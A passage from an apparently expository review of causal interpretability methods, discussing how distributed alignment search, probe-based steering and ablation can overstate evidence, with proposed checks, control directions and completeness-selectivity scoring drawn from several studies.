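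If θ is the angle between Δ and w, editing the activation along the best single direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of editing the whole activation. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last activation before the output. At that angle, the ratio would be about 3.3.

DAS gets much of the way to this maximum. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the wanted answer becomes more probable, so training favours a larger effect even after the edit has matched the effect of really changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS at the last activation in fourteen models, with up to 32 billion parameters. In 1,124 combinations of task and model, editing along some direction could have a larger effect than editing the whole activation, and DAS found such a direction in 1,096 of them. Its median effect ranged from 1.64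 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model.

They then changed only the loss, starting from the same initial directions. When DAS minimised the squared distance from the effect of the real change, it ended up a median of 3 per cent away. Most of the excess therefore comes from the training objective.

Experiments at earlier layers used six small models and patched one position at a time. DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. By another measure, DAS had an effect at 4,300 of the same 18,221 places where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even with help from a second position. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of changing the entire input. Training DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching again removed most of the excess.

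Their proposed check has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the text, and use the larger result as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the chosen direction and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

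They also repeat each edit while holding all later attention weights at their values from the unedited run. The table shows some of their results for a small Qwen model that judges a film review ("I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it"). Each effect is divided by the effect of changing the whole input.

| Place | Reference | DAS | DAS, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
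| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last activation before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", the learned direction works mainly by making later positions attend more to that word. Copying the whole activation hardly uses this route. The excess at the last activation cannot depend on attention, because no attention follows it.

Whole-state patching could understate the network's use of a variable if another feature changed at the same time and had the opposite effect. For example, some of the grammar tasks replaced "minister" with "senators", which changes the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated these tasks with only the number changed, and DAS overshot by about as much as before.

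The check measures the size of an effect and can't establish that a direction is the right one. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7 against 123.6 per cent). Patching the illusory direction in their toy network has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation, so that direction would pass.

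### Directions from probes, sizes from trial and error

Probes and mass-mean directions are less open to this kind of inflation, because researchers fit them without using the network's output. If every pair of inputs changes the activation along one line, then to first order an interchange along the average change has the same effect as patching the whole activation. Across the places in the six small models, leaving out the name task, interchanges along the mass-mean direction had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching. Interchanges along the average output gradient had 0.93 times that effect, and those along the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times, without any training.

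These figures apply to interchanges and, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, do not carry over to steering. Many edits in earlier sections add a multiple of the probe direction, αp. The first-order effect is then α(w·p), which does not depend on how far the input normally moves the activation. Suppose Δ = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and p = (0.98, 0.2). Whole-state patching has no effect and an interchange along p has an effect of only about 0.2, but adding 5p has an effect of 1. A large enough edit along a mostly disconnected probe direction can thus steer the output through the direction's small dormant part.

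Edits made with least-squares probes may be especially likely to work by routes the network does not normally use, since these probes can put heavy weight on directions along which activations barely vary on ordinary inputs. Researchers also often choose the size of the edit and the layers to edit by what works best, as Karvonen did for chess. Trying ten sizes is a far weaker search than training thousands of weights, and it cannot turn the edit towards a dormant direction, but it can enlarge any dormant component the edit already has.

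*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence that size matters. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to models with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could switch on after an edit. Switching them off showed which edits depended on them.

In one experiment, Liu and Chen trained DAS before adding the pathways, so the pathways could not influence the direction it learned, and then multiplied the interchange by up to 4. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range supplied more than half of the answer's margin in 31 to 77 per cent of successful edits. On subject–verb agreement, the share was 2 to 24 per cent. Liu and Chen had designed these pathways to respond to overshoot, so the figures show what oversized edits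 can do, but not how often such pathways occur naturally.

### A real game as the reference

Othello allows a direct comparison between a probe edit and whole-state patching whenever legal play can reach the edited board. For a flipped disc, it would work as follows:

1. Take a game and flip one disc on its final board.
2. Find another legal game that reaches the edited board with the same player to move.
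3. Run the network on both games, and copy the last position's entire activation at the chosen layer from the second run into the first.
4. For each move that becomes legal or illegal, compare the resulting change in log probability with the change that the probe edit produces.

Flipping a disc doesn't change the number of discs, so both games have the same number of moves and their last positions line up. Erasing a disc is harder to match, because the second game would have to be one move shorter, and it would usually be the other player's turn.

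Suppose a probe edit raises a newly legal move's log probability by 7, while substituting the real activation raises it by 5. The extra 2 would then be an artifact of the probe edit. If substituting the real activation had almost no effect, later layers would probably be getting the board state from earlier positions, and the probe edit's success would be weak evidence about how the network ordinarily uses that layer. If both edits changed the log probabilities of all the affected moves by similar amounts, the evidence that the network relies on the probed variable would be much stronger.

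The copied activation also carries traces of a different sequence of moves, while the earlier positions still hold activations from the first game. Averaging over several games that reach the same board would reduce the influence of any one history. Copying every position at the layer would remove the mismatch, but it would also make the first run identical to the second from that layer on.

For probe edits at every layer, the natural reference is the network's output on the second game, because copying the last layer's activation from that game reproduces its output exactly. Hazineh and colleagues judged their single-layer edits against outputs from real games. Copying the second game's activation at the edited layer as well would show how much of the reference output a real change at that layer can produce. Boards that no game can reach have no such reference, although tests on them gave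 some of the best evidence against the idea that the network memorises games.

### Activations outside the natural range

Like a large push, an exchange of natural values can produce an activation that the network would never compute, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common methods, including mass-mean edits and DAS, can produce activations outside the natural range.

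Some of these departures are harmless. If a later layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the layer's output. An unusual combination of values is also harmless if the network uses only the sign of one of them and the edit doesn't change that sign. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs, or causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts.

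Their worked example uses a mass-mean direction at its normal size. One unit in the next layer computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The sums are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit outputs zero for all four.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where the sum is 0.5. The unit switches on, and it alone makes the network answer A. For the other class B activation, the same edit works through a unit that class A normally uses. An edit with the same direction and size can therefore work by the normal route on some inputs and by a new route on others.

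An edit's use of a route the network does not normally use matters a great deal if the claim is that the network relies on the variable, but hardly matters if the claim is only that the edit can steer the network.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edits closer to the natural range without lowering their success rate. They acknowledge that edits closer to that range may still use hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from that range from harmless ones.

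An edit's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether it works by a route the network normally uses. Liu and Chen measured how well the distance to the nearest natural activation identifies successful edits that depend on their planted pathways. On the pronoun task, the AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than chance, so these edits tended to lie closer to natural activations than edits that worked through the model's own mechanism. This is probably because a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

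Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each edit while holding later MLP neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's margin disappeared. This measure had an AUROC of 0.82 or higher when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

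The same test is somewhat reassuring about models without planted pathways. At most 0.2 per cent of successful mass-mean edits, including some at up to five times the average difference between classes, depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, as did at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits with ordinary DAS. The clearest exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had found before and the activations' main direction of variation. In that setting, 49 of the 154 successful edits on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons.

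The low rates do not rule out hidden routes, because the test detected at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz traced much of DAS's excess to attention. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. In Othello, a version of this test could hold neurons within the ranges they have in real games where the same move is legal, which would make it work even for unreachable boards.

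### Why unrestricted nonlinear maps pass too easily

All of these problems arise with linear edits, but nonlinear edits can make the test almost meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study a version of DAS that passes the activation through an invertible map, interchanges some of the new coordinates, and maps the result back. In ordinary DAS, this map is a rotation or reflection.

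Researchers have proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any network that solves a task can be matched with any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes a countable set of possible inputs, a distinct activation for every input at each layer, and, for every output, at least one activation at each layer that leads to it. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's output after the interchange, and select an activation that produces that output, so the map performs the computation that researchers hoped to find in the network.

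The proof does not cover whether a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. They used the name task from the GPT-2 example, again with the order of the names as the variable, on Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, edits produced the intended answer essentially every time on held-out sentences, even in untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, linear maps came close to this only after the model was fully trained.

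They also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items match in the same way, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps found the intermediate comparisons easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. A flexible map can therefore hide where and how a network represents a variable.

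The nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues used on Othello is a less serious case, because they fitted it to predict the board, not to produce the right moves after an edit. It also did not decode the board well from an untrained network. Even so, a simple nonlinear map is enough to stop the test from distinguishing between two labels. In the small Othello model, the map from ownership m and side to move s to the pair (m × s, s) is invertible, and m × s is the disc's colour. Swapping m × s while keeping s fixed would pass the test for "black or white" just as well as swapping m passes it for "mine or yours". A linear map cannot multiply m by s, so with linear maps the choice of label can still affect the result.

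## Checking that an edit changes only the variable it names

An edit can act through the network's normal routes and still lead to the wrong conclusion about which variable the network uses, because a push along one direction also shifts any variable whose direction isn't perpendicular to it. Let p and q be two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5. Adding 4p to an activation raises its projection onto p by 4 and its projection onto q by 4 × 0.5 = 2. If later layers use only q, and a shift of 2 is enough to reverse the output, the edit reverses the output even though the network doesn't use p. The same edit could also reverse the output if later layers used only p, so the output can't show which variable the network used.

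A researcher who suspects that q matters can instead push along p − 0.5q, which is at right angles to q. Adding 5.33 times this vector raises the reading along p by 4 and leaves the reading along q unchanged. Thinking of q is the hard part. Marks and Tegmark did so when they tested a direction for likely text alongside their truth directions.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to score an edit before measuring its effect on the output. They edited BERT's activations for sentences like "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the missing verb should agree with "boy". The edit should change the subject's grammatical number but not that of "keys". The two nouns' numbers are correlated in their Wikipedia sentences, where the second noun is plural about twice as often after a plural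 subject as after a singular one. A probe for the subject's number can therefore gain a little accuracy by also using the second noun's number, and an edit along the probe's direction will then change both.

One set of probes was fitted to make the edits and a separate set, the validation probes, to judge them. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output comes to the intended one. When an edit switches a variable with two values, completeness is the probability the validation probe gives to the new value. For example, if an edit should make the subject plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. When an edit removes the variable, the ideal output is 50/50, and completeness falls to zero as the probe becomes certain of either value.

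Selectivity measures how little the edit changes a variable it should not affect. Canby and colleagues divide the shift in the validation probe's output for that variable by the largest possible shift, then subtract the result from 1. Suppose the edit lowers the probe's probability that "keys" is plural from 0.8 to 0.4. The largest possible shift is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

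2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64

The ordinary average would be 0.70. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so an edit that does nothing, which is perfectly selective but almost entirely incomplete, gets a reliability near zero.

The table gives the scores at BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
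| Reflection along several linear probes (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| One gradient step against a nonlinear probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Combined gradient attacks (AutoAttack) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Repeated gradient steps (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Repeated projection (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial projection (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Reflection was clearly the best edit only in this layer and the two before it. In layers 1 to 9, the gradient edits were the most reliable, and two of them had the experiment's best scores at layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in those layers. They expect a more flexible edit to do extra damage where a linear one is enough.

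The reflection and the repeated projection use the same probes, but the reflection is fully complete and the repeated projection has a completeness of only 0.33. That score means that after the removal, the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83 per cent on average. The score may be partly due to the validation probe. Every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the probe was never trained on activations like those the removal produces, and its output on them may mean little. Canby and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the low scores.

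An edit's reliability also depends on its strength. The reflection scored best with a multiplier of 0.1, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues used 4 in their work on relative clauses. The gradient edits could damage BERT's choice of verb as badly as the reflection did, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. At those strengths, they were almost perfectly complete but much less selective. A researcher who tunes an edit for the largest effect on the output may therefore choose one that changes more than the variable it names.

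### Probes as judges of probes

Using a probe to check an edit that came from a probe looks circular, because the edit will pass if both probes make the same mistake. To guard against this, Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on different sentences, subsampled so that the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent. They left the two numbers correlated in the editing probes' training data, since researchers often can't remove such a correlation in practice. They also found that linear and nonlinear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order, and that the more reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb.

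This deals well with errors caused by correlated data, but not with directions that decode a variable without influencing the output, like the least-squares directions that Emneby and colleagues found. Two probes fitted on separate data could both rely on such a direction, and an edit along it would then score as complete without changing the output. The link with BERT's behaviour is some reassurance, but it came largely from completeness, so it is weaker evidence that the selectivity scores are right. Selectivity also covers only variables that have a validation probe, which in this experiment means the grammatical number of one noun.

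Selectivity can also be checked on the model's output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered language models from one language towards another and tested what else changed. The "axis" at each layer is the principal component that best separates activations for the two languages. On 200 questions from a science test, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 92.0 to 80.5 per cent. Most of the loss came from answers in an invalid format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5 per cent were correct, although excluding the invalid ones may also have excluded some of the harder questions. Stronger steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, so a score based only on language would have been higher for the stronger edit.

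### An edit built from the output

The newest method in this line, HDMI, does not use an editing probe. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) take two words, such as "is" and "are", and move the activation in the direction that most raises the score of "are" minus the score of "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output weights. They evaluate the method with validation probes. The table compares HDMI with an older method on three tasks for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

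| Task | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| | Reflection | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Number of "himself" or "themselves" after a prepositional phrase | HDMI | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| | One gradient step | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Filler–gap sentences, subject version | HDMI | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
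| | One gradient step | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On verb agreement, the gain comes entirely from selectivity. In the second task, the gradient step is more selective but makes only about half of the intended change. The older method does better on the third task, in which a word like "who" stands for something missing later in the sentence. It makes nearly all of the intended change and leaves the other variable alone. That result does not hold in the much smaller Pythia-70M, where HDMI scores a perfect 1.00 and the gradient step scores 0.51.

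Some of the perfect selectivity scores are probably uninformative. Outside the Wikipedia sentences, the variable that should stay fixed is the type of the most recent preposition. In the task of predicting "he" or "she" after prompts like "John walked because", all four methods have a selectivity of 1.00 on both models. If none of those prompts contains a preposition, the validation probe has only one possible answer, so no edit could fail.

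A more basic problem is that HDMI derives its edit from the words the edit is supposed to produce, so a change of verb is not evidence that the network uses the subject's number. Khorasani and colleagues rely on the validation probes instead. High completeness on these shows that pushing the output from "is" to "are" also changes a probe's prediction of the subject's number, but this would happen at the last layer of almost any network that gets its verbs right.

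### What random directions rule out

Most recent steering studies repeat the edit with a random direction of the same length. In Srivastav's experiment, Qwen 3.5-2B was pushed at layer 18 from English toward Chinese by five times the average gap between the two languages. The share of Chinese characters in the replies was 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random push. A push from Chinese toward English lowered the share to 0.001, while a random push left it at 0.866. A disturbance of this size therefore isn't enough by itself to switch the language.

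Random pushes did, however, make some larger Qwen models drift substantially towards English. English output is therefore weaker evidence than Chinese output in those models, because general damage also produces some English.

A random direction is also a weak control. In the 2,048 dimensions of this model's activations, it typically has a cosine of about 1/√2048 = 0.022 with any fixed direction. A random push of length 4 therefore moves the reading along q by about 0.09, whereas a push of the same length along the overlapping direction p moves it by 2. In the opening example, an edit along p would have a larger effect than edits along any number of random directions, even if the network read only q. A larger effect than random directions shows that an edit changes something the network reads, but doesn't identify it.

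*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two harder controls for mass-mean directions. The first shuffles the labels before taking the difference between the class means, keeping the examples and procedure the same, to rule out that the difference between any two halves of the data would steer. The second matches how much an edit disrupts unrelated prompts, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a network by very different amounts. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on held-out prompts, while all the controls stayed near zero. But shuffling breaks the link with every variable correlated with the label, so a direction that carried q would also pass this control. The paper therefore doesn't treat its directions as unique representations of the behaviours.

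### Orthogonal directions

A direction orthogonal to the probe's sounds like a stricter control than a random one. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both in *The Confidence Manifold*, a study of whether models represent the correctness of an answer. They pushed Qwen2-7B-Instruct along a correctness direction while it answered 617 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The error rate fell by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest push away from correctness and the strongest push towards it. The changes were −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 points for an orthogonal one.

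The orthogonal direction was a random direction with its overlap with the variable's direction removed. In this model's 3,584 dimensions, that overlap is typically about 0.017, so removing it hardly changes the vector, and the two controls are nearly the same test run twice. The difference between their results, which ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 points across six models, is therefore a rough measure of noise.

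The Qwen result holds up well against noise of that size, but the Gemma-2-2B result does not. In Gemma, the correctness direction had an effect of +2.8 points, and the orthogonal direction, a random control, had an effect of −4.5. Cho and colleagues subtract the second from the first and report a specificity of +7.3. But the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. If they had drawn the opposite vector, the sweep would have run in reverse, so the control's effect would have been +4.5 and the specificity −1.7. Comparing the sizes of the effects is therefore fairer, and the control's effect was larger than the correctness direction's.

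### Rivals that mean something

Ruling out an effect through another variable q requires testing q itself. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) did part of this for a direction that represents what a user wants from a reply. None of 48 random directions matched its effect, which gives a p-value of 1/49, or 0.02, the lowest possible with 48 controls. The more specific worry was that the direction simply made the model give more feedback. A direction fitted on whether replies contained feedback had a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.13 with the intent direction, so a push of 4 along either one changes the reading along the other by about 0.5 at most. This is much better evidence than the random controls, but it assumes that the model uses the fitted feedback direction. Earlier sections gave several cases where the model did not use the direction a probe found.

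*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) formally requires a comparison with a control concept. The direction for a target concept such as Paris must raise the target's log probability relative to the control's, the control's direction must have the opposite effect, and random directions must do neither. If the control were London and both directions represented only "European capital", pushing along either would raise the log probability of both words about equally, and the directions would fail the test.

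Two directions can overlap and still meet the requirement. Suppose p stands for Paris and q for London, again with a cosine of 0.5. Pushing by 4 along p raises the Paris reading by 4 and the London reading by 2. Pushing by 4 along q raises London by 4 and Paris by 2. Meeting the requirement shows that each direction raises its own concept's reading more than the other's, but a selectivity score would also measure how much the other reading changes.

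*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* applies its control to the output rather than to the direction. After a beginning like "The city of Riga is in", it compares the edit's effect on the correct word, "Latvia", with its effect on random tokens of the same length. Suppose a push towards truth raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and that of the random tokens by 0.2, while a push the other way lowers them by 0.4 and 0.1. The effect specific to the correct word is then (0.5 − 0.2) − (−0.4 + 0.1) = 0.6.

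Over 48 combinations of model and dataset, this effect, divided by the leftover variation, averaged 0.439 for the paper's own probe and 0.155 for mass-mean directions. The direction-finding method of Bürger and colleagues was close to the top at 0.411. These figures ignore the sign of the effect, so a direction would score just as well if pushing along it towards truth made correct words less likely.

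Random tokens are also a poor comparison for "Latvia" because they are implausible as well as false. A direction for likely text would rank "Latvia" above them too. A plausible wrong country, such as Estonia, would be a better comparison.

### Adding a direction and removing it

All these controls concern adding a direction, which tests whether a variable can steer the output. Removing the direction tests whether the network depends on the variable at that layer. Srivastav did both with Qwen 3.5-2B's replies to Chinese prompts, which were 89 per cent Chinese characters before any edit. Pushing the activations at layer 18 towards English by twice the average gap between the two languages lowered this to 0.3 per cent, and pushes towards English worked across much of the network. Removing the language coordinate changed very little in the early and middle layers, but at the final layer it lowered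 the share of Chinese characters to 17.6 per cent.

The network may still use the direction in the earlier layers, even though the effect there is weak. Suppose it stores the language twice, along two perpendicular directions, with +1 on each for Chinese and −1 on each for English. A later layer adds the two values and chooses Chinese if the sum is positive.

| Edit to the first copy | First reading | Second reading | Sum | Output |
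|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +2 | Chinese |
| Remove it | 0 | +1 | +1 | Chinese |
| Add −4 | −3 | +1 | −2 | English |

The later layer reads the first copy on every run, but removing that copy only lowers the sum from 2 to 1, which doesn't change the output language. The dependence would show up in a measure of how strongly the model favors Chinese. Removing both copies would bring the sum to zero. Copies at earlier positions can hide the effect of an edit in the same way, as in Othello.

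Srivastav attributes the large effect at the final layer to a fallback to English and does not take it as proof that the model needs this one axis to represent language. Removal sets the coordinate to its average over both languages, and a model that defaults to English when the language is unclear may respond to that average as it would to English. Running the same removal on English prompts would help test this explanation. If it is right, the replies should stay in English.

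Removing a direction gives evidence that the network depends on it only when the researcher measures the network's own output. Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction in five models and found that a detector's AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.51, about chance. This shows only that the detector depends on the direction, although they conclude that the direction is necessary. Their estimate that correctness occupies at most five "causal" dimensions has the same limitation, because they ran distributed alignment search on stored activations and counted changes in a classifier's prediction, not in the model's answers.

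A new probe may find leftover copies of the variable that the network doesn't use, and such copies don't explain why the output survived a removal. Earlier critics of removal methods had shown that a network can learn to use leftover information if it is trained further, but Canby and colleagues point out that what matters is whether the network already uses it. Removing every copy a probe can find may also do as much general damage as it did in amnesic probing.
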